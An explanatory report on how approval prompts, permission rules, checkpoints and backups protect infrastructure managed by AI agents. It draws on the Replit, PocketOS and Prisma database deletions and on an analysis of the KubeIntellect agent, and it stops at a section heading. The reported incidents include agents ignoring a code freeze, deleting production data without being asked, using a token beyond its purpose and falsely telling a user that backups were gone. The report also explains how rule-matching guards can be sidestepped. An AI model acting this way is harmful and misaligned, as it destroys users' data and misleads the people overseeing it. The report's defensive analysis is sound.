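# Clarifying questions, human approval and checkpoints as safeguards for AI agents that manage infrastructure

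## How AI agents run infrastructure, and where they can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next step. Companies now let agents manage infrastructure, meaning the servers, databases and networks their software runs on. Most of this work is routine, but it includes destructive actions, which delete, overwrite or disable something and are hard or impossible to reverse. In incidents involving Replit and PocketOS, agents deleted production databases, which serve real users, without anyone's approval.

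Engineers have a few safeguards against this. The agent can ask a person what a request means or whether to go ahead. It can keep a memory of the work, so that it still follows a warning days later. The software around it can save copies of various things, though only some of these copies help after an accident. These safeguards act at different times and on different objects, and a company may have all of them and still lose a database.

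### The loop, the harness and the credentials

According to Anthropic's guide *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent works in a loop, gathering context, acting, and verifying the result, and these phases blend into one another. One task can involve dozens of actions in sequence. The user can interrupt at any point, but otherwise the model chooses each command.

A model on its own only produces text. The software that turns that text into action is called the harness. According to Anthropic, the harness includes file access, command execution, memory loading and permission controls. Every tool call passes through it, so it is the natural place to pause a call, refuse it or show it to a person before it runs.

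Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a system uses to identify who is calling it. Claude Code uses the user's own credentials, so it can run any command that the user could run from the terminal. A developer with administrator rights over production therefore gives the agent those rights too, even for a task that doesn't need them. Other designs don't give the agent direct access to credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which a vault holds certain access tokens and a proxy makes calls on the agent's behalf, so an attacker who tricks the agent can't steal those tokens. However, the vault doesn't limit what the tokens permit, so the agent can still make a mistaken deletion through the proxy if the token allows it.

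### Kubernetes and Terraform

*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) distinguishes four ways of managing a cloud: program libraries, the command line, infrastructure as code, and clicking through a web portal. All four end in calls to the provider's API, the interface through which software requests changes.

Kubernetes runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Each cluster has a control plane that manages it and one or more worker nodes. The programs run in pods, which are small groups of containers, and a scheduler assigns each pod to a node. Namespaces divide the cluster into sections. Kubernetes' *Share a Cluster with Namespaces* gives the example of a development namespace with relaxed rules and a production namespace with strict ones. A single command can delete a namespace and everything inside it.

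Each request to a Kubernetes cluster has a verb. Get, list and watch only read, while create, update, patch, delete and deletecollection make changes. Deletecollection deletes a whole collection at once. The server denies requests by default. According to Kubernetes' *Authorization*, some rule must allow every part of a request, or the server rejects it with a 403 "Forbidden" response. An operator can therefore issue a credential that allows reading everywhere but deleting only in the development namespace. Members of the built-in administrator group system:masters bypass all these restrictions.

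Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, is the best-known case of infrastructure as code. Engineers describe in text files which servers, networks and databases should exist, and Terraform makes reality match. HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform* sets out the three main commands:

- `terraform plan` compares the files with the real infrastructure and lists the changes it would make. It changes nothing.
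- `terraform apply` makes such a plan, asks the user to confirm it and carries it out.
- `terraform destroy` removes everything that the current working directory and workspace manage, again after a confirmation.

Terraform keeps a state file that records which real object each configuration block describes. Deleting a block can therefore delete a server, because Terraform plans to destroy any object that is in the state file but no longer in the configuration, as HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains. The state file also determines what `terraform destroy` destroys. If one state file covers both a test database and a production network, the command destroys both.

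An ordinary change can also destroy a resource. Some settings cannot be changed while a resource is running, so Terraform destroys it and builds a new one. Yang and colleagues give the example of moving a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud from the "standard" to the "spot" type. Azure requires tearing down the machine for this, though a user might well assume that it keeps running.

### From "remove the old test databases" to a deletion

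Suppose a developer at a fictional online shop tells an AI agent to "remove the old test databases" and steps away. The shop's cluster has a `test` namespace with three databases. Two have been idle since spring. The third, `billing-test`, began as an experiment, but the finance team now keeps real invoices there.

The instruction is underspecified, meaning it leaves the action, its target or its permitted extent open. "Remove" could mean shutting a database down or erasing its disks. "Old" has no cutoff date. "Test" might refer to a name, a namespace or a purpose. It is also unclear whether the backups are included.

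The agent first lists what is there, which only reads data and does no harm. At this point it could ask for clarification, which means asking what the user wants before choosing an action. For example, it could ask whether the request covers `billing-test`, which received new entries this morning. Asking could save the invoices, but the model has to notice that there is something to ask, and a database with "test" in its name does not look doubtful. The developer might also give a wrong answer because they have never heard what finance does with the database.

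Workflow memory, the agent's record of its instructions, earlier steps, results and decisions, acts at the same point. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, Claude Code condenses it into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. If the developer mentioned the invoices at the start of a long session, the summary could omit the warning about finance but keep the request to delete.

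Next the agent picks a command. The shortest is `kubectl delete namespace test`, where kubectl is the command-line tool for Kubernetes. The command's blast radius, meaning how much is affected if the action goes wrong, is all three databases and anything else in the namespace. According to Kubernetes' *kubectl delete*, the command prompts for confirmation only if the caller adds the option `--interactive`. A dry run is also available, but on the client side it prints only the object that the command would send, which here is the namespace and not its contents.

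An approval step would come here, between the agent's choice of an action and its execution. The harness pauses and runs the action only if a person permits it. In Claude Code's manual mode, as Anthropic describes it, the prompt shows the exact command with a short description, and the user can accept, refuse, or accept and stop further questions about similar commands. The developer comes back and sees a request to delete the namespace `test`. The prompt is accurate and matches what the developer asked for, but nothing on the screen mentions invoices. An approval step can stop a wrong action only if the person already knows enough to recognise it as wrong.

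Clarifying questions and approval prompts are easy to confuse because both ask a person for input, but they have different triggers. *KubeIntellect* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, 2025), a paper on an agent for Kubernetes, groups both under "human-in-the-loop" interaction. Anthropic's toolkit for developers handles both through the same function, but as two distinct events, one when a tool needs approval and the other when the model asks a question. The model asks a question when it judges that something is unclear. An approval prompt depends on rules in the harness, which may instead let the call through before anyone sees it. Neither safeguard replaces the other. A developer who answers "yes, all the old ones" has not agreed to delete a namespace, and it is possible to approve that deletion without ever considering what "old" meant. The two overlap in one case. A refusal in Claude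 Code can include a comment, which goes back to the model as the reason, so a well-explained refusal also works as a late clarification.

If the shop had managed its databases through Terraform, the agent would have cut three blocks from a file and run `terraform apply`. Terraform would then have listed the three databases by name and asked for confirmation, which is a better display than the bare kubectl command. But the agent runs the command, so the question may never reach the developer, and it is an approval step only if someone has arranged for a person to answer it. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, the `-auto-approve` option skips the confirmation, even for deletions. An agent can also save a plan to a file and pass that file to `terraform apply`, which Terraform treats as approval. If prompts are switched off and the agent does neither, the command fails, which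 is the safer default.

### Instructions and enforced rules

The developer might have written a standing instruction never to delete a database without asking. In Claude Code, such instructions go in a file that the model reads at the start of each session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes these files, and the notes the agent saves for itself, as "context, not enforced configuration". They make the desired behaviour more likely but don't guarantee it. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, Anthropic recommends a hook, a check that runs before the tool call.

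A rule is enforced when software imposes it and the model cannot override it. Claude Code enforces its permission rules this way. The harness checks each tool call against the rules that deny calls, then those that require asking the user, then those that allow calls, and it applies the first rule that matches.

These rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same action written another way. In Anthropic's example, a rule against `git push`, which uploads code, does not catch the same upload written as `git -C . push`. Anthropic cautions that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. A rule that requires approval for `kubectl delete` would likewise miss a deletion made inside a script or by `terraform apply`.

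Terraform's safeguard against deletion has a different weakness. An engineer can mark a resource with `prevent_destroy`, and Terraform then rejects any plan that would destroy it. But the mark sits in the resource's own configuration block, and HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* states that removing the block removes the protection. An agent told to remove a database would naturally delete the block, removing the safeguard without intending to evade it. In *Prevent_destroy with apply*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user replying to nurhun says the only sure remedy is a policy in an external system, and adds that many services offer such a setting on individual resources.

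One reason to place the strictest rules close to the resource is that scripts, typed commands and Terraform runs all end in API calls, so a credential without permission to delete blocks deletion by any of them. The operator still has to consider which other permissions could be used to destroy data. For example, Kubernetes exec runs commands inside a container, so an agent that has exec but not delete may still be able to open the database's console and drop the tables.

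Whichever verbs an agent is allowed to use, Kubernetes authorizes its requests using only a fixed list of attributes, including the user, verb, resource and namespace. That list doesn't cover whether finance keeps its invoices in the database, so a request to delete the database passes if the agent is allowed to delete things in `test`. Enforced rules can keep the accident out of production, but someone still has to find out what the developer meant.

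### After the deletion: checkpoints and backups

After the cluster accepts the command to delete a namespace, the namespace shows as "Terminating" for a while and then disappears. By then it is too late to ask whether to delete it, and what can be recovered depends on what was copied elsewhere.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's own working state at a particular point, from which it can resume. LangGraph, an agent library from the company LangChain, saves checkpoints as the work proceeds. LangChain's *Persistence* lists their uses as continuing a conversation, resuming after an interruption and recovering from a failure. Anthropic's hosted service also supports recovery, but does so by keeping a log outside the harness. When a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. Being able to resume is valuable for long tasks, but an action that has already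 run may run a second time.

Suppose the shop's agent saved a checkpoint just before the deletion, and the developer reloads it. The agent goes back to the point where it had three databases on its list and had deleted none of them. Reloading the checkpoint doesn't restore the databases, so the agent's state no longer matches the actual cluster.

Claude Code uses "checkpoint" in another sense, for copies of files taken before the agent edits them. The user can restore these copies to undo the edits, but Anthropic states that checkpoints can't undo actions on databases, APIs and deployments. In the Terraform version of the accident, a successful rewind could therefore be misleading. Restoring the edited file brings back the three missing blocks. The next `terraform apply` then creates three new databases, because the resources in those blocks are no longer in the state. The new databases have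 the right names and settings, but they are empty unless the configuration points to a saved copy of the data.

Undoing an agent's actions means returning the infrastructure to an earlier state, either by reversing the actions or by restoring a backup, which is a copy of the data. Reversal is enough if the agent only shut a database down. If the agent erased the data, the shop needs a backup to get its invoices back. The audit trails that Yang and colleagues propose as a basis for recovery are of limited help in that case, because a log can show which database the agent deleted but does not normally contain the rows. Restoring a backup does not recover invoices written after the last copy or make up for the hours of downtime, and the backup may disappear along with the original if it sits in the same namespace or if the same credential can delete it.

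### What each safeguard contributes to the expected loss

A small formula helps to keep these effects apart. It is a bookkeeping device and not a finding from any study:

expected loss per task = p(1 − cd)(1 − r)L

Here p is the chance that the agent proposes a harmful action, c is the share of harmful actions that reach a person in time, and d is the share of those that the person refuses. People therefore stop a share cd of the harmful actions, and the remaining 1 − cd run. L is the loss if nobody undoes any of the resulting damage, and r is the share of that damage that somebody undoes.

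Clarification and memory affect p, approval affects c and d, and undo affects r. Agent checkpoints have no separate letter because reloading the agent does not restore any data. They raise p if a resumed agent repeats a deletion.

In this example, which uses invented values, an agent proposes a harmful action in 2 per cent of tasks. A person sees 40 per cent of those proposals and refuses half of them, so 80 per cent of the harmful proposals go ahead. Each would cause a loss of $100,000, but 80 per cent of the damage can be undone. The expected loss is therefore 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.2 × $100,000, or $320 per task. The other rows change only the approval step and the undo step.

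| Situation | c | d | r | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $320 |
| Nearly all harmful actions reach a person | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $210 |
| People also refuse most of them | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | $58 |
| More prompts, but less attention to each | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.8 | $324 |
| Careful approval, no usable backup | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | $290 |

More than doubling the share of harmful actions that reach a person cuts the loss by only about a third, because people still approve half of them. Even if every harmful action reached a person, the loss would not fall below $200. In the more worrying fourth row, people skim the extra prompts, their refusal rate drops to 20 per cent, and the shop ends up slightly worse off than when it asked less often. Knowing that a product has an approval step is therefore little help in estimating the loss until somebody has measured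 both c and d. Without a backup, careful approval leaves the shop about where it began, as the last row shows. By contrast, a question that halves p halves the loss in every row.

The formula leaves out the cost of people's time and of refusing harmless actions. It also gives only an average. At the starting point, an average loss of $320 per task means losing $20,000 about once in every 62 tasks. And r has to be measured by the amount of damage rather than the number of incidents. If nine accidents cost $10,000 each and are fully undone, while a tenth costs $910,000 and cannot be undone, a company could report that it recovers from 90 per cent of its accidents even though it recovered only 9 per cent of the money.

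## Replit and PocketOS: production databases deleted without approval

In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a business network for software companies. In April 2026, another agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Both agents had written instructions to be careful, but no person saw either deletion before it ran. Both companies eventually recovered their data, which many early reports missed.

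### Replit: a code freeze that nothing enforced

Jason Lemkin, the investor who runs SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent by "vibe coding", which means describing the software in plain language and letting the model write the code. According to SaaStr, the app used one database for both experiments and live records, though the team had assumed there were two.

Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. SaaStr counted eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* also reports an instruction to make no more changes without explicit permission, and SFist (2025) mentions a directive to show all proposed changes first. These instructions amounted to an approval step that relied on the agent to enforce it. SaaStr concluded that Replit's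 architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce.

During the freeze, some database queries returned no results, and the agent responded by running destructive commands on the live data. SaaStr lost records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work because it had "destroyed all database versions".

This was false. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reverted database changes along with the code. Neon, whose database technology Replit used for this feature, describes the saved versions as checkpoints of code and data. So a Replit checkpoint held more than the agent's working state, and restoring one could bring deleted records back.

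Reports disagree about who restored the deleted data. Fortune (2025) and Gizmodo credit Lemkin, while a news article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Lemkin may have used Replit's restore function, which would fit both versions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, quoted by Dhaka Stream, wrote that Replit had backups and a one-click restore for the whole project. SaaStr confirms that the recovery succeeded but writes that the agent's false statement nearly prevented it.

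Masad called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and a postmortem. Within about a week, Replit was testing separate development and production databases, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. The company also announced a planning-only mode and gave the agent access to Replit's documentation so it would describe rollbacks correctly. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

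Replit now says that its agent cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. Publishing the app can still delete live data, because Replit then applies changes in the development database's structure to production. If a column was removed in development, publishing removes it and its data from production too. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user's approval.

The separation also complicated recovery. According to Replit's page on rollbacks, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses to include it, and even then restores only the development database. Restoring the production database requires a separate procedure, a point-in-time restore, which returns it to a chosen earlier moment.

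### PocketOS: a token made for domain names

PocketOS's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* about 30 hours after the deletion. According to the account, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

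The agent needed an API token for this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domain names, and Crane did not know that it permitted anything else. The agent used the token in a `curl` command, which sends a request directly to a web address, to call Railway's `volumeDelete` function. Railway's API required no confirmation. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

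The backups were lost too, because Railway kept a volume's backups with the volume. Crane restored the newest copy still available, which was three months old, and spent the next day helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers were arriving to collect cars. Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest.

Railway replied a few days later in a blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab wrote in the post that the company had recovered the database and the customer was running again with all its data. This account conflicts with Crane's post on two points.

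Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS's token had account-wide scope, the broadest available, and lists narrower tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. So Crane was wrong to say that every token was unlimited. But none of the narrower tokens is limited to particular operations, and PocketOS had wanted one that could only edit domains. Railway offers finer permissions only for third-party apps that act on a user's behalf.

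The accounts also differ on the lost data. Railway's later statement should take precedence, since Crane was writing before the recovery. Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters whether or not a customer sets up backups. Abdelwahab adds that the ordinary backups looked unavailable because the API call had also deleted their entries. Tom's Hardware likewise reports that PocketOS got its data back. The OECD's machine-written entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. By Crane's account, the 30 hours were how long PocketOS had waited for an answer about recovery, and customers were by then operating again with gaps in their data.

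Customers could not have counted on such a recovery. Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but it immediately erased those deleted through its API. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, who had asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Yet Railway's chief executive first told Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

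Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that API deletions now wait 48 hours too, and Railway also delays backup deletions. In the thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer, meirelon, received a restoration link by email after deleting a volume in August. The thread also shows a drawback of the delay, because the volume stayed visible and meirelon, thinking the deletion had failed, kept repeating the command.

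### Which safeguards would have changed the outcome

In both cases the rules against destructive changes existed only as text. PocketOS's agent had been told never to guess, and its system instructions forbade destructive commands in git, the version-control program, unless the user asked for them. Cursor also advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, according to documentation Crane quotes. Crane does not say whether these were switched on or whether Cursor was set to ask before running shell commands. He cites a Cursor employee who in December 2025 acknowledged a "critical bug" in how Cursor enforced Plan Mode, which is meant to keep an agent read-only until the user approves.

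Some controls were enforced, but they did not prevent the deletion. Railway checked the token and found it valid. The 48-hour delay existed only in the dashboard, which the agent did not use.

An enforced approval step would probably have saved SaaStr's data. Lemkin had forbidden all changes, so he would have had reason to refuse almost any request to alter the database. Whether approval would have saved PocketOS's data depends on what the prompt displayed. The word `volumeDelete` might have alarmed a developer who had asked for a credential fix, but the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a developer who took it for a staging volume could have approved the deletion. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, for example by text message or email. Such a message would also need to name the database and the service that depends on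 it.

Narrower credentials would have prevented both accidents without relying on anyone's attention. Replit would first have needed a second database, since an agent that can write to the only database can also destroy the live records in it. At PocketOS, a token limited to domains would have blocked the call, as would one limited to staging if the volume belonged only to production. However, a token for the production project might still have allowed the deletion, because Railway's narrower tokens restrict where the holder can act but don't limit the actions allowed there.

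Delayed deletion would have made the biggest difference for PocketOS. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, far inside a 48-hour window. SaaStr would have gained less. Replit now keeps a removed database for seven days, but this does not cover rows or tables that a command deletes from a database that still exists. Recovering those requires a restore.

SaaStr had usable saved versions all along but lacked correct information about them. PocketOS needed a recent backup that it could access itself and that the same token could not delete. With one, it could have restored nearly everything on the first day. The data was eventually restored from Railway's offsite copies, but by then the rental firms had spent a Saturday without their bookings.

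### Why the agents' confessions are weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not read Railway's documentation and had "violated every principle" it was given. Replit's agent similarly wrote that it had "panicked". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises treating such details skeptically because some come from the chatbot.

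A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by continuing the conversation plausibly. When Crane asked, the conversation already contained the deletion and the rules, and the question implied that something had gone wrong. An admission of breaking the rules was a likely answer, whatever produced the original command. The model works from the transcript and has no log of the computation behind its earlier choice.

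Parts of a confession can still be useful, because a person can check them. The transcript would show whether anyone requested a deletion, and Railway's records show what the token permitted. Nobody can check in the same way whether the agent "guessed". The one easily tested statement by Replit's agent, that the data was beyond recovery, was wrong. The PocketOS confession also does not mention the token's account-wide scope or the missing delay. Both mattered more to the outcome than the agent's reasons, and the companies could actually fix them.

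### July 2026: production treated as a scratch database

On 28 July 2026, a command that sounds harmless destroyed the database of a developer's personal project. The AI Incident Database records the case as *Incident 1676* (2026), and Antipov (2026) gives a fuller account in Russian in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a live database at the hosting service Supabase and allowed it to repair the schema (the definition of the tables) on its own.

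The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database toolkit Prisma that compares versions of a schema. For some comparisons, Prisma replays all earlier changes in a "shadow database", a scratch database that it wipes at the start of each run without asking for confirmation. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma wiped production and began rebuilding it from outdated files. This reset all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared because the old files did not include them. Within minutes the agent stopped and reported that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

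Prisma already enforced approval for a closely related command. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* explains that the tool detects Claude Code and several other agents and requires explicit confirmation before `prisma migrate reset`. That check did not cover `migrate diff`, which does the same damage when given the wrong address. An approval prompt from the harness might not have helped much. The developer would have seen a request to run a comparison and would have had to notice which database's address followed the shadow-database option.

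Prisma responded by removing the shadow database from version 8. Madden (2026) writes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that warnings fail with agents partly because such tools' error messages include the option that bypasses the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task uses it. Madden is promoting Prisma's new version, but the explanation of the shadow database agrees with Antipov's. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds production credentials from opening its own connection and running any command.

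### What incident collections can and cannot count

The cases that reach the news are dramatic, such as these three and the Terraform deletion at the data community DataTalks.Club. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) covers more ordinary failures, drawn from 16,586 issue reports on the public GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which reports concerned safety, which left 789. Human annotators read these and confirmed 547 failures, all from normal use without an attacker. Each report could carry several labels.

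Of the 547 failures, 134 (24.5 per cent) involved destructive operations, which the study defines as permanent deletions that nobody authorized. Only violations of explicit instructions were more common, at 221. Not all 134 involved databases; in the study's example of the category, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code.

The study provides less evidence about causes. Al Hasan and Biswas note that public reports rarely include a record of the agent's internal execution, which makes it hard to separate the model's errors from those of the software around it. They tried to do so for only 15 cases, attributing nine to the model and six to the software. Some of their examples of causes rely on what an agent wrote afterwards, such as one agent's admission that it "was taking shortcuts", so they have the same weakness as the confession at PocketOS.

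These figures don't show how often agents fail per task, because people who file issues don't report how many tasks went well. The 24.5 per cent is a share of confirmed failures. The 134 cases could have come from 134,000 tasks, which would mean an agent destroys something once in a thousand tasks, or from 134 million, which would mean once in a million.

The number of failures is uncertain too. People are more likely to report severe and visible damage, companies often deal with accidents privately, and this study's filter was designed to exclude false cases even if that meant missing some real ones. Popular tools get more reports simply because more people use them. Trends are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The number of failure labels per month rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, but this could reflect more users, more reporting or worse agents.

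Incident collections are also a poor guide to whether approval steps work. When a developer reads an approval prompt and refuses a deletion, there is no accident to report, so the collections mostly omit successful refusals. Measuring them requires logs of all the approval prompts that people saw.

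## KubeIntellect: a Kubernetes agent that asks questions and saves its state

KubeIntellect is an open-source agent from the University of Bologna that manages a Kubernetes cluster through a chat window. It asks clarifying questions, waits for approval at certain points and saves checkpoints. Its developers, Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, counted how often it stopped to ask a person something, which cannot be learned from collections of incidents, but they did not report the answers. The project has since released a second version with stricter rules, and two other designs from 2026 put tighter limits on what an approval permits or what an agent can propose.

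### From a chat message to the cluster

The 2025 paper follows the request "List all pods and identify those with errors in each namespace" through the system. A language model first checks the request. It rejects greetings, gibberish and questions unrelated to the cluster. It also checks the user's role, so someone with read-only access can't ask for a new pod. It then passes on a structured version of the request, with what the user wants and the relevant parts of the cluster.

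A supervisor, which also relies on a language model, decides which of ten specialised agents should do the work. Each agent has its own tools and covers an area such as logs, metrics, configuration, access rights or deletion. In the example, the supervisor first calls the configuration agent to list the pods in every namespace. It then calls the logs agent to search each pod's logs for errors, and combines the results into one answer. The tools reach the cluster through an encrypted tunnel, and Kubernetes permissions limit what each agent may do there.

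If no existing tool fits, the supervisor calls the code generator, which writes a new one in Python. The generator runs the script in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and checks the output for errors and forbidden behaviour, such as unauthorised file access. If the script passes, the generator adds it to the toolbox, where other agents can use it immediately.

This makes KubeIntellect more flexible but harder to constrain. An operator can review a fixed list of tools before connecting the agent to a cluster, but cannot review tools the agent hasn't written yet. The test run is also a problem, because the only way to show that a tool for deleting pods works is to delete some. A realistic test therefore needs a spare cluster or risks making the change before anyone has agreed to it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini list data leaks and persistent malicious code among the risks of running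 generated Python, and they suggest using predefined commands instead of free-form code.

### Where KubeIntellect asks for clarification or approval

In the 2025 paper, KubeIntellect asks for clarification or approval when the language model finds something ambiguous or uncertain, either when the request arrives or after an agent returns a result. If the model finds nothing unclear in the fictional shop's request to "remove the old test databases", the supervisor can pass it to the deletion agent, whose tools include `delete_namespace_resources`.

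KubeIntellect's guide to human approval is more specific about the version with the code generator. It lists two confirmations:

- **Before the code generator starts**, the LangGraph library halts the workflow until the user approves. The software enforces this pause.
- **Before a deletion**, the deletion agent writes a chat message naming the resource and asks the user to confirm. No software holds the deletion back if the model skips the question.

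So the system enforces approval for writing code but only requests it for deletions. The guide mentions no confirmation for other changes, such as scaling a service down to zero copies.

Another project page, KubeIntellect's *AI-Powered Kubernetes Debugging & Management*, describes stricter behaviour, in which the user sees a preview of every change, including deletions, and LangGraph enforces the approval. The two descriptions can't both be right for the same version. The guide is better evidence because it gives the LangGraph setting, which lists only the code generator.

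The enforced pause comes before KubeIntellect writes the code, so the user agrees to "new code/tools" without seeing what the code does. The pause also depends on the PostgreSQL database that stores KubeIntellect's checkpoints. If that database is unavailable, KubeIntellect turns off the approval step. It would be safer to refuse to generate code until the database came back. The approval step also doesn't work for requests without a user ID.

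### Temporary memory and saved checkpoints

KubeIntellect keeps its workflow memory in two places. Temporary memory holds intermediate results while a request is running. In the example above, these would include the list of pods that the logs agent needs from the configuration agent.

KubeIntellect saves checkpoints to the PostgreSQL store at predefined decision points. They contain the supervisor's decisions, the agents' outputs, the tools' responses and any conclusions drawn from them. These records let KubeIntellect resume an interrupted workflow, wait while a person decides, and keep an audit trail. A checkpoint for a pending code approval lasts an hour, after which the user has to start again. Like other agent checkpoints, these don't back up the cluster's data.

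Saved information can also go out of date, because other people and programs keep changing the cluster. Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini write that earlier versions of KubeIntellect sometimes reused stale memory, such as outdated metrics. They changed the prompts and the rules for coordinating agents, and added logic that invalidates old memory. The problem did not recur during their evaluation. But they describe no test designed to provoke it, such as changing the cluster between two related questions, so it is unclear how well the fix works.

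### What the evaluation counted

Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini tested KubeIntellect on a live cluster of four machines running 170 pods in 18 namespaces. They gave it 200 different requests in plain language, of which 40 (20 per cent) needed clarification from the user at the start. Later in the process, 118 agent responses triggered either a clarifying question or an approval request.

That makes 158 interruptions for 200 requests. At that rate, someone who made 50 requests a day would have to answer about 40 prompts. The paper doesn't separate questions from approvals among the 118, and some of them were about creating and registering tools. If each of the 77 requests that needed a new tool caused one approval prompt, those prompts would make up about two thirds of the 118. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often a person reviewed a change to the cluster.

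The code generator produced a working tool for 63 of those 77 requests and failed on the other 14 after three retries. The authors say they later resolved these failures by improving the prompts and the registration process.

The paper reports a 93 per cent success rate in creating tools, but 63 of the 77 requests that needed a new tool succeeded, which is 82 per cent. The 93 per cent matches the share of all 200 requests that did not end in a failed tool (186). The abstract also reports "100% reliability" across the 200 requests, but that can only apply to the 123 that existing tools handled, since 14 of the others failed.

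Neither percentage measures safety, because a tool can pass its tests and still act on the wrong database, and a failure to build a tool deletes nothing. The authors report that all answers except the 14 failures were valid and free of misinterpretations, but don't explain how they judged this.

The evaluation also leaves out the figures needed to judge the safeguards:

- how many harmful actions the agents proposed
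- how many of these a person stopped
- how many a person approved by mistake
- what happened to the same requests with the safeguards switched off

Without these figures, nobody can estimate p, c or d in the formula for expected loss. The 40 initial clarifications are also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 200 requests were ambiguous. If 60 were, KubeIntellect missed at least 20 of them, but if only 30 were, it asked at least 10 unnecessary questions. A more informative test would run the same requests with and without the safeguards on copies of a cluster that contained traps, such as a "test" database that holds real invoices.

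### Version 2: approval for every change

A revised paper, published in the *Journal of Grid Computing* in 2026, describes "mandatory human approval on every operation that changes cluster state", according to the University of Bologna's *New 2026 publications* (2026). In the 2025 design, a pause usually depended on the model detecting that something was unclear. The counts from the 200 requests are from that older design.

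The project's software has changed in the same direction. KubeIntellect's home page now labels the first version "legacy". According to KubeIntellect's *Architecture*, version 2 gives the main model three tools, one to run kubectl commands and two to query metrics and logs. These tools don't include the code generator, so an agent can no longer change the cluster through a program it has just written.

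KubeIntellect's *Security Model* describes what happens when the model wants to run a kubectl command:

1. The software checks whether the command involves a protected resource or namespace. Passwords and other secrets are always off limits, for example.
2. It checks whether the user's role allows this kind of command.
3. If the command would change something, LangGraph saves the state of the work and pauses.
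4. The user sees the command and replies. "Yes" or "approve" runs it, and any unclear reply counts as a refusal.

According to kube-q's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, the project's terminal program shows the exact command before the user decides whether to approve it. Closing the program counts as a refusal, and so does running it in a mode where nobody can answer.

The cluster's own permissions also limit what the agent can delete. By default, KubeIntellect's account cannot manage namespaces, so `kubectl delete namespace test` should fail even if the shop's developer approves it. An operator can still allow the account to delete individual database workloads and their requests for disk space. The agent might then delete the three databases one by one, and a prompt would at least include the name `billing-test`. But it could also delete them in a single command with `--all`, and then the prompt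 might not include the name.

The two pages conflict on some permissions. According to *Architecture*, users with the "operator" role can drain a machine, which moves its pods elsewhere, but according to *Security Model*, they can't. A company that relies on these roles should test them on its own installation.

Version 2 also handles stale memory in a simpler way, by discarding earlier findings at the start of each turn and fetching a new list of pods and recent warnings, which takes about 150 milliseconds. It cuts off the list and the warnings at 8,000 characters each, so its information about a large cluster may be incomplete. The model receives at most the last 20 messages of the conversation, but a person can pin a note that KubeIntellect adds to every later prompt.

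A pending approval can still become outdated, because version 2 sets no time limit on it. The project advertises this as a convenience, since users can approve an action hours later. When they do, KubeIntellect resumes the paused command instead of starting a new turn with fresh information. Suppose the agent asks at 9 a.m. to delete an empty database, and the developer agrees at 3 p.m. If finance started using the database at noon, the approval step would not reveal it.

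### Approvals that cover one exact call

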